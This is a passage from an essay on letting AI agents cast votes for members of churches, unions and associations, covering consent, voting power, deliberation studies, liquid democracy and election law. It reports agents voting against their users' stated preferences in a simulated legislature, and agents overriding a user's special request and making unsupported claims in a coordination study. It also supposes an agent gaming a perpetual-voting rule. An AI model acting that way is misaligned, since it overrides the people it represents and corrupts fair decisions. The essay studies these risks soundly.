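One risk, which the class also noticed, is that an agent meant to learn a member's views may supply them instead. On many issues the students weren't sure what they thought, and they sometimes felt that the AI was doing the thinking for them. The same could happen to a member who has no view on a merger, whereas a group's charter at least comes from outside the model.

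### When students couldn't stop their agents

A week later the class put the agents into a simulated legislature, where the agents voted on the three proposals that had divided the students most. Each agent had 100 tokens it could use to buy other agents' votes. Once an agent accepted a deal, the software enforced the agreed vote. Students could watch their own agent's reasoning on a screen but couldn't redirect it or veto its actions.

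One agent sold its vote on the proposal its student cared about least and used the tokens on the other two. Another voted against every one of its student's preferences and gave no clear reason. A third changed sides on the proposal its student cared about most. That student suspected that the agent had no reason to resist pressure because she had told it what she believed but not how strongly.

Many agents also paid others to vote as they would have voted anyway. The tokens had no value outside the game, which may explain some of the carelessness. The simulation ran once, and *Training AI to Govern for Us* acknowledges that the game's rules may have shaped the results.

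The second student's experience is still a useful warning about consent. She had trained the agent herself, so she knew its values as well as anyone could, and she could see the vote going wrong as it happened. But she couldn't stop it because she had no override. For the same reason, a group agent shouldn't make binding deals over a member's vote before that member has had time to object.

### Corrections on Habermolt

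Habermolt's users can override their agents but rarely do. Low and colleagues found that, of 91 users whose agents ran on the site's own system and had submitted an opinion, only 8 had ever revised one. The site sends a weekly email that links to the page for correcting a likely mistake.

The other 83 may have been satisfied, or some may never have looked. The opinions that agents wrote from memory were so similar that they are unlikely to have all been accurate. Nothing on Habermolt is binding, and people might take more care over a vote that counts. However, most individual investors ignore shareholder votes, which do count.

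On Habermolt, agents with longer profiles of their users wrote opinions that were, if anything, slightly more like everyone else's (a correlation of 0.15). Agents that users ran on outside systems wrote opinions about as alike as those of the site's own agents. Interviews on the specific topic seemed to help more than longer profiles, so a group could ask members a couple of questions about each ballot instead of compiling a long profile of each one.

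Agents also didn't apply corrections to their earlier contributions. When a user fixed an opinion, the agent usually updated its profile and would do better in later discussions, but the user had to find and fix each earlier contribution on a similar topic. This took more work when the agent had done more for them. In a group that votes every week, a member who finds a mistake should get a list of the open ballots it affects, along with any closed ones where the agent made the same mistake.

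Low and colleagues note that the site can't distinguish a user correcting the agent from one who has changed their mind, and they suggest asking the user. A group needs to distinguish both cases from a third, in which the agent applied the charter correctly but the member disagrees with it. If the agent misread the charter, the group should correct the agent for every member. A change of mind or a disagreement with the charter should affect only that member's vote, unless the group amends the charter.

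### A group default that members adjust

A compromise is to start every member on the group's agent and let them change it. Some of BlackRock's larger clients already have this option. They pick a voting policy, make their own decisions on the topics or companies that matter most to them, and leave the rest to the policy.

In the hillwalkers' association, a member could override the agent's vote on the gravel path, or change the weights so that wild land counts double in every later ballot. Changing the weights saves work but is easier to get wrong, since few people can predict what a new weight will do. The agent should show which past votes the new weights would have reversed, and let the member undo the change.

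This kind of agent needs much less information than a purely personal one, because the member only has to describe where they differ from the group. "Follow the union, except on two-tier pay" is a complete instruction. When the member hasn't expressed a view, the agent can fall back on the group's position instead of the model's defaults. No one has tested whether it would predict members' votes better than the agents in the Stanford class.

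The difficulty is that most people won't adjust anything. Suppose an association has 10,000 members and 6,000 of them disagree with the agent on a motion. If 9% of those override it, about the share of Habermolt users who ever revised an opinion, the motion passes by 9,460 votes to 540. More generally, if a share *d* of members disagrees, they can defeat the agent only if the share of them who override it is more than

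1/(2*d*)

With 60% against, that is 83% of them. Even when every single member disagrees, half of them have to act.

The default affected how many British union members paid the political levy. Members paid unless they opted out until a 1927 law, passed after the General Strike, required them to opt in. The share who paid fell from about three-quarters to about half. Some of those who stopped paying may have supported the levy but never filled in the form, while others may have paid before only because they had not opted out.

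The safest agent would cast no votes for a member until the member has seen a few sample votes and switched it on. The permission should then expire after, say, a year unless the member renews it. Exxon's programme sends an annual reminder but keeps voting for shareholders who don't reply, which wrongly puts the burden on them to opt out. On ballots that the group knows to be divisive, the agent could abstain for anyone who hasn't confirmed its choice. These limits would shrink the bloc, so a union that needs a united vote against an employer might ask members to commit themselves for that ballot alone.

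Some churches will object to letting members adjust an agent, because they hold that members may not pick and choose among doctrines. These churches could keep the official position fixed and still let members override the agent's vote. The agent would tell a member what the church teaches, then record the vote the member wants to cast.

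## What happens when many agents vote together

A member can fully control their own vote and still have far less influence than someone in another group. People have equal votes if each person's vote counts once, and equal power if each person has the same chance of changing the result. Equal votes give people equal power when they vote as individuals on a yes-or-no question, but may not when agents vote in blocs.

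### Equal votes and equal power

The *Banzhaf index* measures a voter's power. LibreTexts' *Calculating Power* starts by listing every combination of voters that has enough votes to win. A voter is critical to a combination if the combination would lose without them. A voter's index is the number of times they are critical, divided by the total for all voters.

Suppose 100 people belong to three groups: A with 49 members, B with 49 and C with 2. Each group's agent casts all its members' votes the same way, and a measure needs 51 votes to pass.

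| Groups in favour | Votes | Critical groups |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A and B | 98 | A and B |
| A and C | 51 | A and C |
| B and C | 51 | B and C |
| A, B and C | 100 | None |

Each group is critical twice, out of six times in total, so each holds a third of the power. If a group's members share its power equally, a member of C has 24.5 times as much as a member of A or B, although everyone has one vote.

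Now suppose one member of B leaves the agent and votes alone, so the votes are 49, 48, 2 and 1. By the same calculation, A's share of the power rises to 42%, the largest gain, although nobody in A did anything. B's share falls to 25%, the same as C's. The member who left has 8%, about 12 times the average B member's share before the change.

A bloc can also have votes but no power. In one example from the county board of Nassau County, New York, three large districts each held a third of the power and three smaller ones held none, according to Moravian University's *Calculating Power*. One of the smaller districts, North Hempstead, had 21 of the 115 votes, but they could never change the outcome.

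The index treats every combination of voters as equally likely, which is a poor assumption for agents that follow published charters. C decides every vote if A and B are rival parties that never agree, but none if they always agree. A group's power also doesn't automatically belong to its members. A member can affect the result through the bloc only by changing the group's vote, and an agent bound to a charter gives them no way to do that on the day of the vote. Splitting each group's votes to match its members' views would bring power more in line with votes, as in the earlier arithmetic of bloc votes.

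### People who belong to several groups

Many people belong to a church, a union and a party at the same time. This matters when several groups' agents vote in the same body, but causes no difficulty on a union's own ballot, where only the union's agent votes.

Suppose a residents' association of 1,000 people votes on whether to support a new casino. The local church has 500 members and its agent votes no. A union has 400 members and its agent votes yes because of the jobs. Two hundred people belong to both groups. The 300 residents in neither group split 170 to 130 in favour.

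| Rule for the 200 people in both groups | For | Against | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both agents cast a vote for them | 570 | 630 | Fails |
| Each agent casts half a vote for them | 470 | 530 | Fails |
| They choose one agent each (150 union, 50 church) | 520 | 480 | Passes |

The first rule gives 200 people two votes each. Labour's leadership elections worked this way until 2014, so someone in a local party and two affiliated unions could vote three times. The second rule keeps everyone to one vote, but when a person's two groups disagree, the half-votes cancel out and that person in effect abstains.

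Letting members choose is the best of the three. They could choose a different agent for each subject, such as the union's for pay and the church's for schools. This would require a register of who had chosen which agent. An independent body should probably run it, because European data protection law treats religious belief, political opinions and union membership as sensitive. If a member hasn't chosen, the ballot should go to them. Giving the vote to whichever group registered them first would make the groups race to register people.

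### Agents that argue before they vote

In many groups, people discuss, draft and amend a proposal before they vote on it. Agents that take part in the discussion can have unequal influence even if their votes count equally. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, by researchers at the University of Chicago and Google DeepMind, measures this in 5,947 simulated deliberations.

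In each one, five agents represented five simulated people and discussed how to divide a budget among four AI safety priorities. Another AI, the "Policy Writer", revised a draft budget after each round. The researchers randomly varied the agents' instructions, speaking order and underlying model. They then compared each person's preferred budget with the final one:

similarity = 100 − ½(|*a*₁ − *b*₁| + |*a*₂ − *b*₂| + |*a*₃ − *b*₃| + |*a*₄ − *b*₄|)

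Here *a* is the percentage a person wanted for each priority and *b* is the percentage the group gave it. If someone wanted 40, 30, 20 and 10 and the group settled on 25 for each, the similarity is 80.

People had more influence if they told their agent to write longer messages, be less cooperative or state their preferences as numbers. Agents that spoke later also had more influence. Claude Opus 5 had more influence than the other four models, and Mistral Large had less. Whether an agent relied on logic or on personal stories made no significant difference.

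A second experiment, with 6,000 deliberations among Google's Gemini models only, helps show how large these effects are. The figures for message length and cooperativeness are based on the assumption that each effect is steady across the range tested.

| Change | Gain in similarity (points) |
| --- | --- |
| Having an agent in the discussion at all | 6.2 |
| Messages of 100 words instead of 5 | 3.4 |
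| Least cooperative instead of most cooperative | 3.1 |
| Stating preferences as numbers | 2.5 |
| Speaking last instead of first | 1.8 |
| Most influential Gemini model instead of least | 1.3 |

The advantage of having a talkative agent rather than a terse one was about half the advantage of having an agent rather than none. In the first experiment, people who told their agents to exaggerate their numbers had less influence than those whose agents stated them accurately.

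The same Gemini model acted as Policy Writer in both experiments, so the results may partly reflect what persuades that model. The results don't apply to a group agent that only votes, since a long explanation doesn't make a vote count more. But if a federation let its member groups' agents draft motions together, a group with a pushier agent could get more of what it wanted into the text. The federation could limit this by capping message length and rotating the speaking order.

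The agents also agreed very easily when money wasn't at stake. In 1,000 deliberations on rules for governing groups of AI agents, the Policy Writer ended every discussion at the earliest round allowed because the agents already agreed. Of the resulting policies, 916 required human approval for some actions. The researchers switched to budgets because a proposal can include everyone's favourite rule when adding rules requires no trade-offs.

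### What people thought of being represented

In the preregistered part of the study, 746 people each went through three processes in random order, on different topics. They rated their satisfaction from 1 to 10:

- **Taking part directly:** 7.6
- **Being represented by their own agent:** 6.9
- **Giving their views to a single AI that decided alone:** 6.1

The researchers report that, in a questionnaire after each process, having an agent closed 68% of the satisfaction gap between the single AI and taking part directly. The same calculation gives about 58% using the direct comparison of the three processes and 40% using the ratings during the discussions. On fairness, the difference between being represented and taking part directly wasn't statistically significant.

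"Taking part directly" meant a discussion with four AI agents. When asked to compare having an agent with a discussion among humans, participants split evenly, but none of them had tried the human version. People changed their own budgets slightly more after taking part (15.4 points on average) than after being represented (13.9). This is a small sign that members lose some opportunity to change their minds when an agent argues for them.

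Participants generally thought their agents represented them accurately. They worried most about manipulation, with 80% moderately or extremely worried, followed by bias and a loss of diversity in the discussion. One participant wrote, "I felt like my agent was steamrolled." Participants with less cooperative agents liked being represented more, relative to taking part directly. If everyone made their agent less cooperative, this advantage would probably disappear and the discussions would get worse.

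The researchers also asked survey participants how much they trusted such agents to represent organisations, and ideologies and worldviews such as religions. These questions are the most relevant to group agents, but the researchers don't discuss the answers. The study therefore supports the idea that people will accept an agent of their own in a discussion, but provides little evidence about whether they would accept one that belongs to their church or union.

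### Votes for absent members

Agents that vote for absent people could make a result more or less representative, depending on how well the agents know those people and how the organisers count the votes. In *Generative AI Voting* (2024), Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras had three language models vote as real voters in US national elections and in a 2023 participatory budget in the Swiss town of Aarau. The version in EPJ Data Science, *Generative AI voting* (2026), covers 363 elections instead of 306 and reaches the same main conclusions. The figures here come from the 2024 version.

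The models' choices matched those of the real voters 82.3% of the time in the two-way US elections. In Aarau, where voters chose among many projects, the match was only 27% on a survey ballot and 5% on the actual ballot. The models (GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B) are old, and current ones would probably do better.

The usual rule for participatory budgets, which the researchers call "greedy", funds projects in order of popularity until the money runs out. The *method of equal shares* gives each voter an equal share of the budget and funds a project if its supporters can pay for it from their shares. Suppose 100 voters divide £100,000. Sixty of them want three road schemes and forty want a playground, and each project costs £30,000. The greedy rule funds all three road schemes and leaves too little for the playground. Under equal shares, the sixty have £60,000, which pays for two road schemes,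 and the forty have enough for the playground.

With equal shares and a similar proportional rule, the match between the winning projects and those chosen by the real voters averaged 68.8%, 30.7% higher than under the greedy rule. Proportional rules tend to fund more projects, which makes a match easier, but the advantage was still 21.4% when the researchers fixed the number of winners. These rules also recovered more of the original result when AI votes replaced those of absent people. The gain was largest when the absent voters were people likely to abstain, such as those with little interest in politics, rather than people chosen at random.

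The collective results were much more accurate than the individual ballots, presumably because many errors cancelled out. A group agent can't rely on this because it gives every absent member the same vote, so if it misjudges a project, it makes the same error for all of them. It also lacks each voter's own project preferences, and leaving these out reduced the match more than leaving out anything else.

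The format of the ballot can also change how an agent votes. When the researchers switched formats, for example from approving projects to dividing points among them, people's choices stayed about 97% consistent, while GPT-3.5's were only 72% consistent. A group should test its agent on the same question in several formats before letting it fill in complicated ballots.

### Groups that always lose

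A group with a fixed charter may lose the same kind of vote year after year. *Perpetual voting* rules try to prevent this by giving more weight to people who have lost in the past. In one such rule, Perpetual Consensus, every voter starts with a weight of 1 and gains 1 after each round, while those who backed the winner share a charge equal to the number of voters. With 60 people who always want one thing and 40 who always want another, the weights develop as follows:

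| Round | Total weight of the 60 | Total weight of the 40 | Winner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 60 | 40 | The 60 |
| 2 | 20 | 80 | The 40 |
| 3 | 80 | 20 | The 60 |
| 4 | 40 | 60 | The 40 |
| 5 | 100 | 0 | The 60 |

Everyone is then back at a weight of 1. The larger group has won three rounds out of five and the smaller group two, in proportion to their sizes. Under simple majority voting, the larger group would have won all five.

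These rules depend on people turning up. Shah, Abels and colleagues (2025) found in *Artificial Delegates Resolve Fairness Issues in Perpetual Voting with Partial Turnout* that absences led to longer losing streaks and more unequal influence. They then gave each absent voter a delegate that had learned the voter's preferences, held only that person's vote and couldn't pass it on. In most cases, this restored fairness to a level not significantly different from that under full turnout.

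These delegates each represented one person, as in the other studies of absent voters. A group agent could distort a perpetual rule, because it would build up weight for silent members each time it lost a vote they might not have cared about. An agent could also game Perpetual Consensus by voting against popular measures it doesn't mind passing, which avoids losing weight for being on the winning side. People could do this too, but an agent could calculate in every round whether it would help.

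### How much members tell their agents

An agent that knows little about its user falls back on the model's defaults. Members could prevent this by explaining themselves fully, but that takes effort, and Chen, Huang and Luo (2025), in *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, show why they might not bother. In their mathematical model, two people each have an agent, and the decision is the average of the agents' positions. The position each agent takes is, on average,

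*λθ* + (1 − *λ*)*μ*

where *θ* is the person's true preference, *μ* is the model's default and *λ* rises from 0 to 1 as the person reveals more. Each person wants a decision close to their own preference but also wants to save effort.

Suppose the default is 0 and both people want 3. With the cost of effort that Chen and colleagues use in their simulations, each reveals two-thirds of their preference, because each relies partly on the other to do the explaining, and the decision is 2. If one wants 3 and the other wants −3, both reveal eight-ninths, because each wants to stop the other's agent from pulling the decision away. Their errors cancel and the decision is 0, the same as they would have reached in person.

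Like-minded people are therefore at greater risk of ending up with the model's view instead of their own, and the problem gets worse in larger groups. When the same calculation is extended to ten people who all want 3, each reveals about a quarter and the decision falls to about 0.8. With 18 or more people, nobody tells their agent anything and the decision is the default.

This is an argument for a group agent. If a union writes one good guide for everyone, the members share the burden, and the problem of waiting for others to do the work mostly goes away. But someone still has to volunteer to write it, and the other members have little reason to check the result. The model also leaves out a lot, including any duty or interest people might feel. In it, nobody reveals everything, partly because Chen and colleagues assume that doing so would be infinitely costly.

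### When too many votes depend on one judgment

Under *liquid democracy*, people can cast their own vote or pass it to someone else, who can pass it on again. Some researchers study it as a way of finding a right answer, such as which of two policies would raise incomes more. *Liquid Democracy* (Kahng, Mackenzie and Procaccia, 2021) shows how this method can produce the wrong answer even if everyone delegates to someone better informed.

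In the simplest example, one person is right 80% of the time and everyone else is right two-thirds of the time. If 101 people vote for themselves, the majority is right more than 99.9% of the time, because their mistakes are independent and most of them are rarely wrong at once. If everyone delegates to the best-informed person, the group is right only 80% of the time.

Kahng and colleagues then prove that if people choose delegates using only what they know about their own acquaintances, no delegation method can both sometimes do clearly better than direct voting and never do noticeably worse in large groups. Capping the number of votes any delegate can hold solves the problem, but someone has to administer the cap centrally.

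There was a real example of this danger in Germany's Pirate Party, where a linguistics professor collected so many votes that *Der Spiegel* described his vote as "like a decree". But an analysis that Kahng and colleagues cite found that delegates with many votes mostly used them reasonably.

Halpern, Halpern and colleagues (2021) reply that the impossibility result depends on who can delegate to whom (*In Defense of Fluid Democracy*). In their model, anyone can delegate to anyone, and voters choose their delegates partly by chance. They prove that for several patterns of delegation, no one is likely to collect too large a share of the votes, and delegation then meets both demands. Other researchers suggest letting people name several acceptable delegates and having the system choose among them to spread out the votes.

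This reply doesn't help a group agent much, because the agent concentrates votes by design. When 10,000 members use it, the group gets one judgment, not 10,000. *Toward Web 4.0* raises a similar worry about capable agents in blockchain organisations. But the comparison only works for questions with a right answer, such as whether a merger will eliminate jobs. Whether jobs matter more than growth is a choice of values, and no delegate is more likely to be "right" about it.

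Choosing the delegate with the best average record can also fail. *Liquid democracy under vote correlation* (Gilbert, Schmid and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when news arrives after people have delegated. Suppose each ordinary voter is right 65% of the time regardless of the news. Each expert in a large set is right 95% of the time normally but 45% after a misleading report, and the two situations are equally likely. The experts have the better average, at 70%, but after a misleading report most of them will probably be wrong. Delegating to them therefore lowers the group's overall chance of a correct decision from nearly 100% to about 50%.

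Gilbert and colleagues' most cautious solution is to delegate only to people who are more reliable in every situation, but there may be few such people. A group should likewise check its agent's results on each type of ballot, because an agent with a high average could still fail badly on ballots where opponents have published a lot of misleading material.

### Rival groups on the same model

Having many agents doesn't ensure many independent judgments if they run on the same model. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten agents on one model made forecasts on 50 questions. Their errors had an average correlation of about 0.68. The number of independent forecasters that *N* such agents are worth is roughly

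*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*)

where *ρ* is the correlation. For ten agents this comes to about 1.4. Adding more hardly helps, since even a million agents would be worth less than 1.5. The ten agents together were right 67.6% of the time, no better than one agent alone (70.2%).

Using different companies' models may not solve this. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions correlated at 0.74 to 0.82. This measure exaggerates the problem, because each error is the forecast minus the outcome. If two forecasters both answer 50% every time, their errors correlate perfectly, even if neither copied the other.

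*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) avoids this difficulty by using multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time on one set of questions, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. If that pattern has continued, better models will make fewer mistakes, but a larger proportion of those mistakes will be the same across models.

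Agents for a church and a union can run on the same model and still vote differently, because their charters differ. Their shared errors matter when both have to judge the same fact. Suppose three groups' agents each have a 20% chance of misjudging whether a merger will cost jobs, and all three groups would oppose one that did. If the agents err independently, at least two of them are right about 90% of the time. If they always err together, all three are right 80% of the time, and their unanimous vote will look like strong evidence even when it is wrong. A shared weakness would also let one piece of misleading text in a proposal affect every group at once.

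Federations could ask their member groups to disclose which model they use. They could also have people check the main factual claims before the agents vote, which would deal with shared errors more directly than using a mix of suppliers would.

### One agent each or one for everyone

Separate agents can also do worse than a single agent because they fail to work together. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested AI agents on 77 tasks in which several users needed the same limited resource. In all four settings tested, a single coordinator that served everyone did better than teams in which each user had their own agent.

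In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. With Claude Opus 5, a coordinator achieved 64% of the best possible value. Separate agents achieved 30% if they could message each other and 7% if they couldn't. Many agents did nothing, especially in large teams. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen.

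In another setting, closer to a group decision, 4 to 16 users placed a joint food order or booking, and one of them had a special request, such as eating early because of medication. The coordinator met the request about twice as often as the teams did. The agent that placed the order had nearly always been sent the request, but in a third to a half of cases it hadn't read it before acting. In 65% to 77% of team runs, depending on the model, an agent also made a change that went against the request. Agents made unsupported claims about people in more than half of the runs with Claude models, although the judge was Claude Opus 5, one of the models tested, and nobody checked its judgments against human ratings.

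None of these tasks was a vote, and a formal ballot prevents some of the failures. For example, an agent that stays silent in a negotiation loses its user's share, but a ballot can prompt every agent for an answer. The results apply more to the bargaining before a vote. The agents in the Stanford class's simulated legislature also made poor deals at that stage.

Using a single agent for everyone as a remedy would put all the votes under one judgment, and the people in the pluralistic-agents study liked a single AI least. Paliskara and colleagues got good results from changing the procedure while keeping the agents separate. When they reran failed food orders and bookings with Opus 5, 73% succeeded if the final step was blocked until the agent had read all its messages, compared with 46% in a plain rerun. At a simulated clinic, clearer booking instructions raised the separate agents' success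 from 71% to 95%, above the coordinator's 84%. A federation could likewise refuse an agent's vote until the agent has processed every amendment.

Some of the fixes would be harder to copy. In the computing tasks, teams of four and eight beat the coordinator once they had a leader told to put the most valuable jobs first. That works when everyone can agree which jobs are most valuable, but a church and a union that share a ballot may disagree about what should come first.

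## Whether a vote cast by an agent could be legitimate

A decision has *legitimacy* if even the people who lost have a reason to accept it. A result might not be legitimate even if every agent read every amendment and voted exactly as its group's charter requires. Legitimacy is also different from legality. A club's bylaws might let the chair rewrite the agent's instructions on the morning of a vote, and the outcome would then be legal but hard for the losing side to accept. If a church's agent voted for people in a general election, those votes would be unlawful even if a thousand people had freely asked it to cast them.

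In the budget experiment with pluralistic agents, participants rated having their own agent about as fair as taking part themselves. But they had all agreed to the process, whereas a public vote also binds people who never agreed to let agents take part.

### The personal and secret vote

Most democracies expect people to cast their own votes, in secret. Italy's constitution describes the vote as personal, equal, free and secret, and German election law rules out voting through a representative. Secrecy protects people from bribes and threats, because voters who can't prove how they voted have nothing to sell and can safely ignore an order. An agent weakens this protection because it needs a record of a member's vote to cast it, and a vote buyer or a suspicious elder could later use that record to see what the member chose.

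Voting away from the polling station carries a similar risk. The British government's *Elections Bill 2021 Summary factsheet* says that the bill extended polling station secrecy rules to absent voting, to protect people whose votes others might steal.

In Britain, a human proxy can vote for at most two people, or four if at least two of them are registered to vote from abroad, according to the government's page *Voting as a proxy for someone else*. Exceeding the limit is an offence, according to guidance from Torridge District Council. A church that wanted human proxies to vote on behalf of 10,000 members living in Britain would therefore need at least 5,000 proxies.

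Proxies should also find out beforehand how the absent person wants to vote. So a human proxy carries out a choice the voter has already made, whereas an agent that enters a default vote makes the choice itself.

US federal law has a similar safeguard for voters who need help because of a disability or because they can't read or write. They may choose who helps them, but not their employer or an officer or agent of their union. The law doesn't bar them from choosing clergy.

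None of these rules can stop a member from copying an agent's recommendations. Someone who fills in a postal ballot at home can follow their church's voting guide without any official knowing. A member who copies recommendations at least has a chance to reject them before voting.

### A hypothetical case in the United States

The US Constitution mentions neither AI agents nor proxies for voters, so lawyers have to argue from general principles. In *What happens when voters cede their ballots to AI agents?*, the law professor Frazier imagines a state that offers each voter an AI clone built from their social media profiles, tax returns and streaming accounts. The clone fills in the ballot with the voter's permission. In this scenario, turnout rises to nearly 90%, clones cast about a third of the votes, and a losing candidate for the House of Representatives sues.

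The state argues that the Constitution lets it decide the manner of elections, that no federal law bans AI agents from voting, and that proxy voting was fairly common in colonial America. The candidate replies that the founders would never have tolerated a vote cast without the voter's active involvement. The developers argue that the clone is indistinguishable from the voter, so using it is more like searching Google for advice than giving away a vote.

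Frazier sides with the candidate and reads the Constitution as prohibiting any vote that a human didn't explicitly cast. This is one scholar's interpretation, and Frazier cites no court ruling for it. It has some support in the Constitution's text, which says that "the People" choose members of the House, but a court could decide that people who knowingly instruct a clone have made a choice. Frazier also argues that such votes would make people distrust elections, which is plausible whatever the Constitution allows.

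A state would have a weaker case for letting a church's agent vote. The agent would cast the same vote for every member, including those who disagree with the church, so nobody could argue that it is indistinguishable from the voter.

### Undue spiritual influence

An agent that only recommends a vote can also cause legal trouble, particularly for a religious group. British law has prohibited "spiritual injury" to voters since 1883, as Law & Religion UK's *“Spiritual influence” and elections* (2024) explains. The rule was meant for clergy who abused their authority, and its leading cases come from Ireland.

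In 1870, an Irish judge ruled that a priest could advise voters, explain their moral duty and "throw the whole weight of his character into the scale", but could not threaten to withhold the sacraments, promise rewards in the afterlife or call a vote for a particular candidate a sin. In 1892, priests in County Meath read out a letter in which their bishop declared that no well-informed man could remain a Catholic and support the followers of the nationalist leader Charles Stewart Parnell. The courts overturned both of the county's elections.

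The rule was then hardly used until *Erlam & Ors v Rahman & Anor* (2015), a case about the 2014 election for mayor of Tower Hamlets in London. Lutfur Rahman had beaten Labour's John Biggs by 37,395 votes to 34,143. On the last Friday before the election, a newspaper for Bengali speakers printed a letter in which 101 imams and religious teachers backed Rahman. *Undue spiritual influence and the permissible interaction of religion and politics* quotes the letter's call to "unite against the falsehood and injustice".

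The judge, Richard Mawrey, decided that the imams had in effect told devout Muslims they had a religious duty to vote for Rahman, and he saw no meaningful difference between their letter and the bishop's. He overturned the election, but the bribery and voting fraud he also found would have been enough without the imams' letter.

Mawrey seems to have drawn a stricter line than the judge in 1870. The earlier judge let priests tell voters where their moral duty lay, as long as they made no threats or promises. Mawrey objected to religious leaders using their office to convince voters they had a religious duty to vote for a candidate, even without a threat of punishment. An agent's builder would find it hard to know when advice about duty becomes unlawful.

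He also held that the same words could be harmless in a "politically literate" community and unlawful in a traditional one that defers to its clergy. This distinction may be realistic about influence, but it holds devout minorities to a different standard from everyone else. It is also awkward for a national church, whose agent would send the same recommendation to both kinds of community. *Undue spiritual influence and the permissible interaction of religion and politics* criticises the old offence because it was never updated for modern freedoms.

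Parliament has since updated the wording without settling this. The *Elections Act 2022* makes it an offence to place "undue spiritual pressure" on people to make them vote a certain way, but doesn't define "undue". The new wording came into force on 1 November 2023 and covers elections to the UK Parliament, while Scotland and Wales keep the old version for their own elections. In May 2024 the campaign group The Muslim Vote demanded the offence's repeal, Law & Religion UK reports. Election law could change again, as the *Representation of the People Bill* was still in committee in the House of Lords on 1 December 2026.

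### What a church's agent could lawfully recommend

No court seems to have applied these rules to an AI system, but the cases suggest roughly how they would work. Suppose a Catholic association's agent advises members before a British general election:

- **"Candidate A's view of assisted dying is closer to the Catechism than candidate B's."** This is ordinary advice and almost certainly lawful.
- **"As a Catholic, you have a duty to vote for A."** This might have been acceptable in 1870 but probably crosses Mawrey's line.
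- **"If you vote for B, you can't receive communion."** This is a threat of spiritual injury and would be unlawful under either approach.

A more faithful agent could be more likely to break the law. The kind of written guide that kept models firm in FaithfulBench is useful in pastoral advice, but it could make a model as firm about a candidate as it is about sin. A church should test its agent separately on election questions, with instructions never to describe a vote as a sin or a religious duty.

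The Act applies to people, so prosecutors would have to treat the agent as a tool of whoever ran it. They would also have to show that this person meant to influence votes. Intent would be easy to show if the church had written the threat into the guide, but much harder if the model had made it up.

Punishing members afterwards for how they voted is also an offence, even if their vote is only assumed. A parish council could break the law by barring someone from communion for supporting the wrong candidate, even if it knew only that they had ignored the agent's recommendation. This is another reason to keep members' settings away from the group's leaders.

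### Religious appeals in India and the United States

Indian law goes further and bars candidates, and anyone acting with their consent, from appealing for votes on the grounds of religion, race, caste, community or language. In 2017 India's Supreme Court decided by 4 votes to 3 that the ban covers appeals to the voter's religion as well as the candidate's. A separate rule covers threats of divine displeasure or spiritual censure, so a recommendation based on scripture could be unlawful even without a threat, if a candidate had approved the agent.

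In the US, churches and other charities have risked losing their tax exemption since 1954 if they support or oppose candidates. In July 2025 the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) told a Texas court that a church doesn't break this rule when it speaks to its congregation about elections through its usual channels in connection with worship. The filing didn't change the law, and it leaves open whether a chatbot that members consult outside worship services counts as such a channel.

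The US limit on endorsements applies only to candidates. A church may campaign for or against a ballot measure as long as lobbying isn't a substantial part of its activities, so its agent could recommend a vote in a state referendum with less legal risk than in a race for governor.

### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act classes AI systems as "high-risk" if they are intended to influence the outcome of an election or referendum, or how people vote in one. The European Commission's *Recital 62* explains that the purpose is to prevent undue outside interference with the right to vote. High-risk systems can enter the EU market only after a risk assessment.

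These obligations don't apply yet. An amending law published on 24 July 2026 extended the deadlines, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* gives the new date for this category as 2 December 2027. The European Commission has drafted guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, and the final version is due by the end of 2026.

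European Partnership for Democracy's *Intentionality Unlocked* describes the draft's two-part test for high-risk systems. The system must be specifically intended to affect people's choice or turnout, and people must be directly exposed to its output. The draft includes websites that use AI to match voters with parties, and chatbots that promote a candidate or policy. The test applies whether a party, an agency or an advocacy group runs the system. A church or union agent that recommends votes in public elections would therefore very likely count as high-risk. A general chatbot with no safeguard against giving voting advice might count too.

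Under the second part of the test, an agent that recommends a vote to members is high-risk, but one that silently casts votes might not be, because nobody sees its output. The exemption was meant for administrative tools, such as software for campaign logistics, so a court might well refuse to apply it to an agent that votes. Ordinary election law would forbid the silent votes in any case. The Act probably doesn't cover internal ballots in a synod or a union, since the recital refers to the right to vote set out in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights.

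### The case for group agents

Suppose a country changed its laws so that agents could vote. The argument that this would be legitimate has four premises:

1. Many people already vote as their party, union or clergy advise.
2. Nobody has time to study everything on the ballot.
3. Turnout is unequal, so people with more time and money have more influence.
4. A group's values are written down, so anyone can inspect what its agent follows.

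On this view, a group agent only does openly and reliably what loyal members already do. Good evidence shows that voters can do well by following a group's advice. In 1988 Californians voted on five competing ballot measures on car insurance. The political scientist Arthur Lupia found that voters who knew little except which measures the insurance industry supported voted much like those who knew the details.

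Sanders and Schneier make the general case for AI proxies in the excerpt published by AI Frontiers. They note that representative democracy exists partly because people can't all be present for every decision, and that elected politicians get only coarse signals about what voters want. Voting guides already run to several dense pages per question, but with proxies a ballot could have hundreds of items, each with more than two options. They also note that poorer people vote less, and hope that equal access to proxies would give everyone a more equal say.

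The argument is about personal proxies, so it needs some changes to fit a group agent. It also has a gap, because an agent that only recommends a vote would still follow the group's advice, save members time and have a text they can inspect. Only unequal turnout gives a strong reason for the agent to cast the vote as well.

Group agents might not make turnout more equal, because group membership is unequal too. Suppose 400 of 1,000 people belong to a church, and 60% of them usually vote, compared with 40% of the other 600. Each side casts 240 votes. If the church's agent votes on behalf of every absent member, the church's side casts 400 votes to the others' 240. Its share of the vote rises from 50% to 62.5%, although its members are 40% of the people. The least organised people, who often vote least already, would lose influence.

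A country could avoid this by giving everyone an agent, including people who belong to no group. But that would be the personal proxy Sanders and Schneier describe, which doesn't require churches or unions to cast anyone's vote.

### Following advice and handing over a vote

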